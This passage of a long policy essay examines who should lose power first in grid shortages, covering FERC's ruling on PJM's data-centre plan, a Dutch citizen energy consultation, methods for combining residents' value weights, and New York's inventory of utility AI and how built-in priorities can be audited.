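FERC rejected both the early cuts and the rules on bringing new generation. It found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). The Hill's report, excerpted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), quotes the commissioners as writing that the law leaves retail sales "to the states alone".

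FERC rejected the plan mainly on grounds of state authority but kept two small pieces of it, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). One piece appears to be a register of large consumers, since Breslin's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (2026) reports that changes to how the grid tracks these consumers will go ahead. The register was the least controversial part of the plan. In a PJM poll of 66 stakeholders, 82% thought that large consumers should have to register so that data centres would pay for the capacity they need.

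JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* explains that FERC rejected arguments that data centres built beside power stations fall outside its authority, so it has not left data centres to the states in general. In June 2026, it approved new PJM services for consumers who accept limits on their electricity use. It agreed that some of these consumers should lose power before the volunteers who are paid to cut their use, partly because they do not pay for generating capacity. FERC evidently accepts a lower priority for consumers who choose a lesser service.

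PJM also has no confirmed right to turn data centres away. Its independent market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may refuse large consumers it cannot reliably serve, but RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reports that FERC denied the complaint in March. Together, the two decisions leave the states mostly responsible for protecting households from a shortage that crosses state borders.

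FERC's doubt about discrimination is more interesting morally than the question of jurisdiction. Federal law forbids only "undue" discrimination, so a grid operator may treat consumers differently if they differ in a relevant way. PJM argued that large new consumers were a separate class because they had caused the shortfall by arriving without new generation. FERC's doubts about that argument would not bind a state that adopted the same ranking for its own retail customers, though the state would still need a good answer to them.

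According to the law firm White & Case, FERC had ordered grid operators to justify their rules for large consumers or propose new ones. The operators responded on 16 November. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed to study applications from large consumers and power stations together in a single one-year review. Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for consumers that bring their own capacity, and cost transparency. PJM's new proposal concerns who connects and when, rather than who loses power, but it could make shortages less likely by revealing earlier where demand is outrunning supply.

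### Should newcomers bear the shortage?

The main moral argument for PJM's plan is that those who cause a shortage should bear it. If data centres account for 30,000 of 32,000 MW of growth, it seems unfair to black out a family that uses no more power than it did ten years ago.

But it is hard to say which consumer causes a shortage. Switching off a 50 MW steelworks helps just as much as switching off a 50 MW data centre, and the shortage would be smaller if either were absent. Blaming the newest consumer is like judging a car charger by its marginal emissions. This kind of reasoning helps to predict the effect of a decision but does not settle who should bear the consequences.

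Existing consumers also contributed to the shortage, because the price cap in PJM's auctions protects them from higher bills but limits what a new power station can earn. The size of the shortage is also uncertain. Analysts cited in Howland (2026), *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, said PJM's emergency purchase of capacity might shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW after utilities lowered their forecasts for large consumers.

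A better argument is that companies building new data centres have notice. Families and established firms made their plans when the grid had power to spare, whereas a company that builds a data centre under the new rule knows the terms and can decide whether to accept them. This explains the cut-off date. The argument from cause does not, because a data centre opening in May 2027 would add as much to the shortage as one opening in July, but only the second would have faced the early cuts.

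Notice is fair only if the newcomer has a real alternative. PJM says that data centres are connecting faster than power stations can be built, so a company opening in July 2027 probably could not have brought a new power station in time. It could have delayed its opening or accepted the risk of cuts. A large company can tolerate that choice, and is in a much better position than a household that loses its heating without warning.

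### Equal treatment and date of arrival

Ranking by date has a long history in much of the western United States, where the holders of the newest water rights lose their supply first in a drought. The rule is predictable and hard to manipulate, but it protects wasteful old uses against valuable new ones. PJM's plan had the same weakness. Its definition covered every kind of large consumer, so a new 60 MW medicine factory could have lost power before an old data centre that mines cryptocurrency.

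Equal treatment allows a grid operator to treat consumers differently if the difference between them is relevant to the burden imposed. A large site with backup generators can usually give up grid power with far less harm than a household can, which is a good reason to cut it first. But this reason applies to old and new data centres alike. The proposal from Virginia is therefore easier to defend than PJM's, because it would let states designate large consumers regardless of when they arrived.

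The best reason to prefer PJM's version is that it gives companies an incentive to bring new generation. If old and new data centres had the same priority whatever they did, a company that brought new generation would get no extra protection. A state could keep the incentive by cutting off all large consumers before households, starting with those that had not paid for new supply.

### Data centres that serve hospitals

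Some data centres run hospital records or emergency call systems, so cutting off data centres first could harm the people the rule aims to protect. A hospital that shares a feeder with homes poses a similar problem, but a data centre's operator can often reduce only part of its load. Suppose a 100 MW site uses 4 MW for an ambulance service and the rest for training AI models. If the utility disconnects the whole site, the ambulance service depends on backup generators. If the utility instead asks for a 60 MW reduction, the operator can pause some of the training and keep the ambulance service running.

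PJM's plan asked for reductions in megawatts, which makes the second approach possible. But the data centre operator would then need its own ranking of customers, and might rank them by what they pay. A state could require the operator to protect emergency services, but the state would then have to inspect the priorities set in private software.

PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) would also have let data centres keep all their computers running by switching to backup generators. This would have protected their customers and freed power for everyone else, but many backup generators burn diesel, so people living nearby would have breathed the exhaust. In some emergencies, the federal energy secretary can allow these generators to run beyond the limits in their permits. A ranking that counts only lost electricity leaves out the harm from the exhaust.

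### Paying for consent

Voluntary contracts seem to avoid the moral question, since nobody has to decide whose consumption matters least if enough consumers offer to stop for a price. Besides money, data centres can gain a faster grid connection. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) describes companies willing to offer flexible consumption in return for one, although they and the utilities still lack common operating guidelines.

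Voluntary cuts are probably the best way to handle most shortages. A company knows better than a regulator which of its work can wait, and it can refuse a bad offer. The services that FERC approved in June suggest that getting a company's consent also deals with the complaint about discrimination.

Contracts still leave two moral decisions. The first is who pays the volunteers. If the cost goes on everyone's bills, households pay data centres to relieve a shortage the data centres helped cause. PJM's plan also left this open, since it capped the rate of compensation for the early cuts but let the states decide who would pay and whether a data centre should receive anything. The second decision is how to rank the remaining consumers, without their consent, if the volunteers run out, as they did in Texas in 2021.

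### Texas made a law, Germany declined to make a list

Texas had already passed a law on large consumers, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. It mainly covers consumers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut them off during load shedding, with exceptions for critical industrial sites and gas facilities. Without this equipment, rotating outages among ordinary feeders might never reach large data centres, which often connect directly to high-voltage lines. The law also requires ERCOT to buy voluntary demand reductions from large consumers.

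This law, too, treats newcomers differently from incumbents. But the Texas grid is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction over wholesale power, so the legislature could decide the issue itself. An elected body also has a better claim than a grid operator's board to decide which citizens and companies should go without power.

Germany chose differently when it feared a gas shortage in 2022. The law already protected households and hospitals, but the Bundesnetzagentur would have had to ration gas among industrial firms. It published criteria for individual decisions rather than a fixed order of cuts. These included the urgency of the situation, the size of the plant, the notice it needed, the economic damage, the cost and time of restarting, and the importance of its products to the public. The agency argued that the right choice would depend on conditions nobody could predict, such as the weather,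 the gas in storage and the needs of neighbouring countries. Germany never had to ration gas, so the criteria remain untested.

Case-by-case judgement can take account of a medicine factory that a rule based on dates would miss. But firms cannot prepare for a decision that hasn't been made, and they have more reason to lobby the people who will make it. Under PJM's rule, companies would have known in advance exactly how to avoid the early cuts. In a gas shortage, pipelines and storage usually give officials hours or days to decide, but the Texas power grid came within minutes of a total blackout. An electricity regulator can therefore decide case by case only in the slower part of an emergency, and needs an order of cuts ready for the rest.

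### Software and a disputed priority

PJM's proposed register would hold each large consumer's size, location, starting date and backup generation. With that information and a record of who had brought new capacity, a program could have applied PJM's priority in a fraction of a second. The calculation is much simpler than the negotiations in the Bremerhaven prototype, but it would have been harder to determine whether a program could rightfully apply the priority.

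The American reliability standard that PJM cites requires utilities to obey PJM's operating instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A software agent that carried out every instruction automatically would ignore these exceptions, but having it try to interpret the Federal Power Act during an emergency would be worse. Lawyers and regulators have to decide beforehand when the legal exceptions apply, and the software needs a record of their decisions.

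Engineers could store each priority with the rule that authorises it, the area where it applies, and its start and end dates. If a regulator struck down the rule, the utility could then delete that one entry. The utility would have to retrain a program that had learned the priority from rewards, like the agents in the Lyon simulator, and then check that the old preference was gone. Recording the area matters because some utilities in PJM's region serve several states, which may now adopt different rankings.

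The utility would also have to decide what the program does after the entry is deleted, because removing a priority does not make the program neutral. Without PJM's early cuts, the existing order applies again. If the paid volunteers and the backup generators are not enough, a new data centre has the same priority as the households around it, unless a state decides otherwise.

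## Asking residents to set the priorities: the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation

FERC left American states to decide whether new data centres should lose power before households. Another way to set such priorities is to ask the people they will affect. In 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked its residents what should guide its energy policy. The consultation was meant to advise the municipal council and produced no grid software, but computer scientists have since used the answers to test how a program could take its priorities from a whole population instead of from a designer or, as in the Lyon simulator, a single owner.

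### Six options and a hundred points

*When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation* (Itten and Mouter, 2022) describes how several wind projects in Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the northern province of Friesland, had led to conflict between residents, energy companies and the municipality. The municipality also had to contribute to a regional energy strategy, with the aim of producing half its energy sustainably by 2030. It turned to researchers at Delft University of Technology who had developed Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE). In a PVE, people see the options a government is considering, their effects and any limits, and then advise the government on what to do.

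The council set no conditions beyond the legal requirements of the regional strategy. In March 2020, 45 residents spent a day with seven experts and drafted six options, including large-scale storage, which the municipality had not considered. For five weeks in April and May, residents aged 14 or over could divide 100 points among the options online. They could also explain their choices and say how much each option worried them.

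*1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente* (Spruit and Mouter, 2020) reports the answers of 1,376 people, or 1.8% of residents in that age group. The worry score in the table ranges from 0, if nobody was worried about an option, to 2, if everybody was very worried.

| Option | Average points | Participants who gave it nothing | Worry score |
|---|---|---|---|
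| The municipality takes the lead and makes things easy for residents | 31.6 | 160 | 0.85 |
| Residents do it themselves | 23.4 | 275 | 1.01 |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 16.2 | 380 | 1.02 |
| Focus on storage | 13.9 | 402 | 1.03 |
| The market decides | 9.9 | 611 | 1.24 |
| Become the energy supplier of the Netherlands | 5.1 | 800 | 1.21 |

The points work as weights rather than a strict ranking. Only 191 people gave the favourite option more than half their points, and the options do not exclude one another, since a municipality can take the lead and also build storage. The options also concern who runs the energy transition and where generation goes, and none covers whose electricity should be cut first.

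### The reasons behind the points

People often chose the same option for different reasons. About half the comments on the favourite option mentioned leadership, but some residents wanted the municipality to help, while others wanted it to take control or even use compulsion. Some people who favoured a few large sites thought this was efficient, and others wanted to spare the rest of the landscape. Many distrusted companies from outside the region. TU Delft's English summary quotes one person who expected "ridiculous constructions from which certain people can get very rich".

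People rarely mentioned fairness when explaining how they allocated their points, but 14% of those who described their worries did. Some feared a repeat of what happened in neighbouring Groningen, where the whole country profited from natural gas and the province was left with the damage. Others pointed out that tenants and people without savings could not easily generate their own power. Spruit and Mouter suggest that people rarely gave fairness as a reason because none of the six options seemed fairer than the others.

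A program that learned only from the points would therefore infer that these residents cared little about fairness, even though none of the options let them choose it.

### What the council did with the advice

Twelve residents, chosen from the participants to be as varied as possible, then met three times to turn the results into advice. Burgerforum Súdwest-Fryslân's *De energietransitie als ‘samenbeschikking’ van gemeente en Mienskip* (2020) gives the council five principles: preserve residents' happiness, strengthen communities' control over their surroundings, help residents and the municipality decide together, share benefits and burdens fairly, and plan for the distant future. Fairness returned to the list because people had read the written worries as well as the scores. Under that heading, the forum asked the council not to add to the burdens of areas that had already borne many.

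The council adopted the advice in full on 29 September 2020, according to Gemeente Súdwest-Fryslân's *De RES in Súdwest-Fryslân* (2021). Itten and Mouter add that the vote was unanimous and that two concrete decisions followed. The municipality would allow no more wind turbines in the IJsselmeer, a large lake and nature reserve, and it would buy part of an existing wind farm so that some of the profit went to the community. (Mouter had helped to run the consultation, so an outsider's account would be stronger evidence.)

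The municipality is more cautious in its own account. It says the principles would guide its energy and heating plans, but that the executive still had to work out in 2021 how to apply them, for example in affordable permit procedures and the protection of vulnerable areas. A council can easily agree on such broad principles because they leave most of the trade-offs open. For example, the advice includes both preserving the landscape and sharing burdens fairly with future generations, but a wind farm may make the burdens fairer while harming the landscape.

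A similar process can have less effect elsewhere. *Combining online and offline participatory processes for local policymaking* (Mouter, Turkenburg and colleagues, 2025) examines three Dutch cases in which a small group deliberated after a large online consultation. Policymakers gave the combined advice more weight than they would have given either part alone, but the three governments differed in how fully they implemented it.

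### From answers to value systems

Before a program can use such answers, someone has to turn them into a value system for each person, meaning a set of values and their relative importance. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 876 participants from Súdwest-Fryslân, whose value systems another team had already estimated from their choices and reasons. The five values were cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

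Each value system consists of a set of weights for the five values, which add up to 1, and a table of the values and the six options. The table has a 1 where the person considers a value relevant to an option and a 0 elsewhere. It matters because two people can give a value the same weight and still disagree about which options serve it.

Suppose a resident gives 60 points to "residents do it themselves" because they value self-determination, and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places because they want to protect the landscape. A simple estimate would give self-determination a weight of 0.6 and landscape 0.4. But if the resident chose the large sites because they are cheaper, the 0.4 should go to cost-effectiveness. The points are the same in both cases, so the estimate depends on how somebody interprets the resident's reasons.

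### Values missing from the list

The five values do not include fairness, even though the citizens' forum made it a principle. They also leave out values that are important to running a grid. de Wildt, Chappin and colleagues (2019), in *Conflicting values in the smart electricity grid a comprehensive overview*, looked for conflicts among seven values: reliability, environmental sustainability, competitiveness, efficiency, safety and health, justice, and privacy. They used software to select 24,799 articles on smart grids, which use data and communication to coordinate producers and consumers. They then searched for articles that mentioned two values together and examined the most cited recent ones.

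They found that smart grids ease an old conflict between a secure supply and a large share of wind and solar power, but cause five new ones.

| Values in conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Privacy against reliability, efficiency and sustainability | Detailed meter data help to balance the grid but can reveal when a home is empty |
| Justice against reliability, competitiveness and sustainability, over access | Everyone pays for solar subsidies, but homeowners with money benefit most |
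| Justice against efficiency | An energy community saves money by using its own power, but its members do not all gain in proportion to what they invested |
| Justice against reliability, competitiveness and sustainability, over location | Clean power benefits everyone but changes the landscape for those who live beside it |
| Safety, reliability and efficiency against competitiveness | New batteries have to be safe and durable but also cheap enough to sell |

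The search found 12,860 articles that mentioned both efficiency and sustainability, but only 126 that mentioned both justice and reliability, the two values most at stake in load shedding. Just 11 mentioned both justice and privacy, which conflict whenever a utility needs health data to decide which homes to spare. These counts depend on word lists that five researchers drew up, and they measure what engineers write about, not how often the conflicts occur. Still, they suggest that a designer who takes values from the technical literature would easily overlook justice.

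A load-shedding program built on the five values from Súdwest-Fryslân would have no term for safety or reliability, so nothing in it would favor keeping a hospital's power on. The residents presumably cared about hospitals, but nobody had asked them about power cuts.

### Five residents and three answers

Even with the right values, a program that acts for everyone needs one set of weights. Lera-Leri and colleagues proposed a family of rules for this, which Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use for comparison. For a single weight, the rule chooses the number w that makes

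|w − w₁|ᵖ + |w − w₂|ᵖ + … + |w − wₙ|ᵖ

as small as possible, where w₁ is the first resident's weight, w₂ the second's, and so on. The number p sets how much large disagreements count. When p is 1, the rule minimises the total distance between the residents and the result, which gives the median. When p is 2, it squares the distances, which gives the mean. As p approaches infinity, only the largest distance counts, and the result is the midpoint between the two extremes.

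In an invented example, five residents give "renewables first" weights of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and each puts the rest of their weight on low cost. Their program scores three supply plans from 0 to 1 on renewables and on low cost, then picks the plan with the highest weighted sum. The plan that uses only renewables scores 1 on renewables and 0 on low cost, the mixed plan 0.8 and 0.5, and the cheapest plan 0.4 and 1.

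| Rule | Weight on renewables | Distance to the unhappiest resident | Total for renewables only | Total for mixed plan | Total for cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median (p = 1) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Mean (p = 2) | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Midpoint (p = ∞) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Each rule selects a different plan from the same resident opinions. An engineer who picks the mean because it is the usual way to combine numbers has made a moral choice, and setting p = 3, which gives about 0.61, would also be a moral choice.

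Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues describe p = 1 as the utilitarian end of the scale, because it maximises total satisfaction, and p = ∞ as the egalitarian end. The first label depends on a resident's dissatisfaction growing in proportion to the distance from their own view. If being twice as far away is four times as bad, the mean maximises total satisfaction and the median does not. A utilitarian designer would therefore still have to find out how quickly dissatisfaction grows with distance.

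The rules also differ in how easily people can manipulate them. If the resident at 0.1 claims to want 0, the median stays at 0.9, but the mean falls to 0.66 and the midpoint to 0.45. The midpoint is especially easy to manipulate because it depends only on the two most extreme answers. If everyone answered honestly, adding another hundred residents at 0.9 would still leave it at 0.5. The median is hard to shift by exaggerating, but a bare majority who agree with each other get exactly what they want.

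### Several agreements instead of one

None of the five residents wanted a weight of 0.68 or 0.5. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues argue that a single consensus may represent nobody, and propose a method that lets people form several groups, each with its own agreement.

In their method, an agent represents each person. It holds the person's value system and a tolerance, which is the furthest an agreement may lie from the person's own view. Two agents are linked if the distance between them is within both tolerances. In every round, each agent updates its weights as follows:

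new weights = old weights + ε × (sum of the differences from linked agents) + α × (pull towards the person's original weights).

It then adjusts the result so the weights still add up to 1. The strength of attraction between linked agents is set by ε, and α shrinks over time so the agents can settle. Links break when two agents drift too far apart, and new links form when others come close. In the end, the agents in each linked group share one value system. The agents repeat the process for the tables of options and values.

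The pull back is stronger on values that a person already weights heavily, which gives people with one-sided views more influence. If only two values are at stake, and a resident who gives one of them a weight of 0.9 forms a group with a resident who gives it 0.6, the formula yields about 0.88 rather than the midpoint of 0.75. Giving strong convictions more influence may be reasonable, but exaggerated answers gain the same influence under this formula.

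With the widest tolerance, all 876 participants formed one group, and their original weights were 0.25 apart on average. Narrower tolerances produced three groups with an average distance of 0.12, then eight with 0.08, then 45, many of which had only one member. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues consider eight groups the best compromise. Participants were generally closer to their group's agreement than to the single consensus that Lera-Leri's rules produced, although the egalitarian rule spread dissatisfaction more evenly over the option tables.

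Much of this improvement comes from allowing more groups. If each of the 876 participants formed a separate group, the distances would all be zero, though nobody would have agreed on anything. The tolerances are also artificial, since the researchers derived them from the distances between participants rather than asking them how far they would compromise. The method is meant to work without a central computer, but every agent in the experiment could reach every other, so its privacy advantage remains untested.

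The eight groups differed sharply. Two ranked "energy supplier of the Netherlands" alone in first place and another ranked it last, even though 58% of participants in the consultation had given it no points. Small group sizes might explain this, but the rankings also come from the estimated values rather than the points themselves. Before relying on the rankings, a municipality should check whether the members of each group gave their points to the options that group ranks highest.

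Several agreements would suit household software, because each charger could follow the weights of its owner's group. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also suggest different policies for different parts of the municipality, which could work if like-minded people live near each other. But a utility that switches whole feeders would have to merge the eight agreements into one and again choose a value for p.

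### Who took part, and who wrote the options

The participants were not typical of the area. About 62% had higher education, compared with 26% of people in the province, and only 26% were women. About 45% generated their own sustainable energy, whereas 13% of local households had solar panels.

Spruit and Mouter reweighted the results to correct for some of this. Participants with the least education gave "the municipality takes the lead" 38.6 points on average, those in the middle 32.6, and the most educated 31.2. Weighting these groups by their shares of the population (30%, 43% and 27%) raises the average from 32.0 to 34.0. Similar corrections for age and sex moved no option by more than about two points, and the order of the options stayed the same.

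Reweighting works only if the people who answered resemble those in the same group who did not. Only 46 young people and 74 people with little education took part, so the results depend heavily on that assumption. Reweighting also cannot correct for enthusiasm about energy, because nobody knows how common that is in the population. A separately recruited panel of 68 people generated less of their own energy and had fewer worries than the other participants. "Residents do it themselves" is therefore probably less popular than it appears.

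Offline participation, the usual alternative, has similar faults. *Including young people, cutting time and producing useful outcomes* (Mouter, Shortall and colleagues, 2021) argues that it can demand so much effort that it mostly attracts people with an immediate interest in the issue. An online form takes perhaps half an hour, so it can reach more people, but they still choose whether to answer.

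Whoever writes the options also influences the result. *Who is listening?* (de Vries, Mouter and colleagues, 2026) compares seven similar Dutch consultations with 28,000 participants in total. Officials and experts still shaped what citizens could say by defining the problem and the options, and participants criticised local consultations most often for being too narrow. People also gave different advice, for different reasons, depending on whether a national, regional or local government was asking. A grid operator would have to decide which level's advice its software should follow.

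Letting residents draft the options, as Súdwest-Fryslân did, is a good partial remedy. But all the options on a list share the same 100 points. If the 45 residents had split "the municipality takes the lead" into a strict version and a permissive one, each version might have scored about 16, and "residents do it themselves" would then have come first.

### Decisions made in seconds

Nobody can consult residents while the grid's frequency is falling, but residents could set priorities in advance, as utilities do with their lists of critical consumers. The harder problem is that opinions about energy policy are very weak evidence of what residents would prioritize in an emergency. For example, a resident's wish for the municipality to take the lead does not show whether they would keep a nursing home powered longer than a water pump.

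A consultation meant to guide software would have to ask about the decisions the software makes. The PVE method suits this because it can show people the effects of a choice. Residents could see a map of feeders, receive an order to cut 20 MW, and watch how many homes, clinics and pumps lost power as they switched feeders off. Their choices in a range of such cases would be more useful than a weight assigned to hospitals, because the effect of a weight depends on the local wiring.

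Engineers could then fit a rule to those choices and show residents what it would do in cases they had not seen. If most of them rejected the results, the rule would need changing before anyone installed it. A municipality would also need the legal power to set the order of priority, a power that PJM turned out to lack for consumers in its states.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all the conditions on a short list of reasonable ones. Suppose three residents rank three places that need power. The first puts the school first, then the shops, then the street lights. The second puts the shops first, then the lights, then the school. The third puts the lights first, then the school, then the shops. Two of the three prefer the school to the shops, two prefer the shops to the lights, and two prefer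 the lights to the school. Majority votes on each pair therefore form a cycle and produce no ranking.

Arrow showed that the trouble is not limited to majority voting. With three or more options, any rule that turns every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must break at least one of three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
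- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow's theorem concerns rules for combining rankings and contains no definition of a fair outcome. It does not prove that every collective priority is unfair or that all rules are equally bad. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, go further than the theorem when they conclude from it that no debate between software agents can guarantee a fair outcome.

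It also does not apply directly to the five residents, who gave numbers instead of rankings. If each of them prefers a result closer to their own weight, the median of 0.9 beats any other weight in a majority vote, and no circle can arise. But circles can arise when people vote on several weights at once, as they would with the five Dutch values. Averages avoid circles, but only make sense if a weight of 0.9 means roughly the same to each resident. Giving everyone 100 points makes the numbers look comparable, but the same number may still reflect different strengths of feeling.

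Grid designers should state which condition their rule does not meet, and test whether adding or removing an option changes the order of the rest.

### When a majority ranks a minority last

Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, 20 of whom depend on breathing machines at home. Those 20 give "medical need first" a weight of 1, and the other 980 give it 0.1. The median weight is 0.1 and the mean is 0.118, so under either rule the people with the most to lose have almost no effect on the result.

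The midpoint rule would raise the weight to 0.55 even if the 20 had no medical needs and simply wanted priority for their own street, so the result supports the egalitarian approach less than it seems to. The rule protects people with unusual opinions, who may not be the people a power cut would harm most. A grid needs to protect those most at risk, and a program cannot identify them from the weights alone.

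Pesch, van Uffelen and Taebi (2025), in *The New Moral Demands of Energy Actors*, argue that people's expressed views are not enough to establish what is just, because they are often arbitrary and susceptible to prejudice and power. They recommend also using theories of justice, and redesigning institutions to remove injustices that people can already recognise. Philosophers disagree too, and nobody elected them, which is a good reason not to let experts write the whole ranking, but it does not give a majority the right to decide everything.

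A majority has the strongest claim to set priorities when its members face the risks they are ranking. Almost anyone may need a hospital one day, so residents who put hospitals before homes are deciding partly for themselves. But when residents vote on which village should get the wind turbines or which district should lose power first, most already know which choice would affect them, so a majority can put the burden on others.

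A town could therefore exempt some protections from the vote, such as a maximum time without heating and a guaranteed supply or working battery for medical equipment. The forum's request to spare areas that had already borne many burdens is such a limit, though it is only advice. Within these limits, residents could decide how much extra to pay for renewable power, or whether the school or the shops should have priority. A court or regulator would have to enforce the limits, because the majority could otherwise vote to remove them.

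## New York's audit of utility AI, and how a built-in priority can be found

A regulator can enforce limits on a program's priorities only if it knows what those priorities are. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator took a first step by ordering companies to list every use they make of AI. The order, which headlines called an audit, opened an inquiry and reported no findings. The lists may show where utilities use AI but not whom the software favours. An auditor can sometimes work that out from the program's choices, because a program that repeatedly gives up one thing to save another shows roughly how much weight it gives each.

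### What New York asked for

On 17 September, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to describe all their uses of AI and hand over their internal AI policies within 60 days. The commission will then compare those policies with "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". Walton (2026) reported the order in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, and Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reprints the details.

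According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must report twice a year and state what kind of model each system uses, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that AI had already benefited New Yorkers but that "any new tools come with risks". The risks listed in the order include invented answers, bias, a lack of transparency, leaks of private data, wrong settings, cyberattacks, and software that fails when conditions change.

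In its first reply, Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting faulty equipment early. National Grid replied that it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing safeguards for customer data.

The order defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. Read literally, this includes a conventional program that minimises penalty prices. But neither news report mentions a requirement to state each system's objective or how it weighs one consumer against another. A utility could truthfully enter "machine learning, used to plan repairs" and leave out that the program sends crews to some districts first. The commission could close this gap by also asking what each system maximises or minimises, and with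 what weights.

Other states are moving in different directions. In October, Connecticut's attorney general petitioned the state's regulator to review utilities' use of AI (Roman, 2026, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*). Arizona had opened an inquiry in March, but its stated subject was using AI to deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2026, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry*). Some advocates of AI tools think regulators are already too cautious. They told Colman (2026, *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators*) that years of rejections had discouraged power companies from pursuing the tools.

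### What AI does on the grid in 2026

Utilities describe using AI mostly to forecast, inspect or advise. Utility Dive lists forecasting weather and demand, managing trees near power lines, and coordinating batteries and flexible consumers. New York utilities also use AI to predict outages, and the state's public power authority uses it to analyse drone images of vegetation. National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to find room on the network for large new consumers.

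In the control room, AI mostly supports people. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes systems that give operators "real-time insights and recommendations" so that they can decide faster. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US energy department's Genesis Mission funds more tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

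Coordinating batteries and flexible consumers comes closer to autonomous control, because nobody approves each thermostat adjustment. Most other software that acts on the grid without human approval is older and simpler, such as the relays that disconnect feeders when the frequency falls. Nobody trained these relays on data, and an engineer can read their settings. So the programs with the most power over consumers are often the easiest to inspect, provided that an inventory of AI includes them.

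Software that only gives advice can still have priorities built into it. A program that ranks power lines for repair affects who will lose power in the next storm, even if a manager approves every repair. Demand forecasts also involve a judgement about harm. If a forecast is too low, the operator may run short of power, and if it is too high, customers pay for power stations that nobody needed. An engineer who trains the forecasting program to treat both errors as equally bad has judged that a shortage does no more harm than a surplus of the same size.

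### Four ways in for an unnoticed value

The most obvious place to look for a built-in priority is the objective function. Regulators commonly judge utilities by how many minutes the average customer spends without power. In these statistics, a "customer" is usually an account. Suppose a repair program that minimizes this figure has one crew and must choose between a street of 40 houses and two apartment towers, each with 100 flats but a single account. The program counts 40 customers on the street and 2 in the towers, although the towers hold five times as many households. It therefore sends the crew to the houses, even though its designers never meant to rank houses above flats.

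A training reward can have the same effect less visibly. Suppose a utility trains a program to turn down electric heating at busy hours, with a reward for each kilowatt saved and a penalty whenever a resident overrides it. The program will learn to choose homes where nobody overrides it. Some of those residents are comfortable, but others are ill or can't work the thermostat. No line of code directs the program towards them, and an engineer who reads the reward formula will see only a sensible respect for residents' wishes.

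Vendors' defaults are a more mundane source of built-in priorities, but probably a common one. Suppose load-shedding software arrives with every feeder at priority 1 and breaks ties by feeder number, lowest first. The utility raises the priority of its hospitals and leaves the rest alone. Feeder 101 then loses power first in every emergency, while feeder 899 hardly ever loses it. The people on feeder 101 have no way to learn why they are always first.

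The last way a priority can enter a system is through a missing variable. *Ethics2vec* (Bontempi, 2025) gives an example from outside the energy sector. Engineers train a self-driving car in the Arizona desert, where there is little to hit, and someone then drives it in the centre of Naples. The car drives as it did before, but the same speed now endangers more people. An Italian owner who accepts that driving style implicitly gives human life a lower weight than the American designers did.

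The same could happen to a program that rotates outages every four hours. Four hours without electricity is a nuisance in a region where most homes burn gas or oil in simple stoves, but it can be dangerous for a baby or an old person in a colder region with electric heating. If the program has no variable for heating, the priority it gives to warmth falls when a utility in the colder region installs it, even though nobody has changed its settings.

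### Reconstructing a decision afterwards

To find a built-in priority, an auditor usually has to start from a decision that looks odd and work backwards, which may be impossible. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says that most utilities would be unable to trace an AI system's actions back to the data and reasons behind them. Wilden reports that outputs nobody can audit are one obstacle to wider use of AI by utilities.

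A Utility Dive article on security software makes a similar complaint. If a monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool passes on 500 of them, the utility should be able to explain why the tool dismissed the other 9,500, but according to the article, most utilities cannot.

This evidence is thin, since it consists of one expert's remark and a second article about alerts on network traffic rather than decisions about who gets power. With conventional dispatch software, an engineer who has saved the inputs can rerun the calculation and get the same plan. A learned program is harder to explain than conventional software, but not necessarily harder to replay. To replay it, the utility has to keep the exact version of the program, the data it received (including forecasts that later turned out wrong), any random numbers it used, and a record of whether a person changed the result.

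The options the program rejected matter just as much. If a log records only "feeder 12 off at 18:04", an auditor cannot tell whether the program chose to cut feeder 12 rather than a clinic's feeder or had no alternative.

### What the existing rules would reveal

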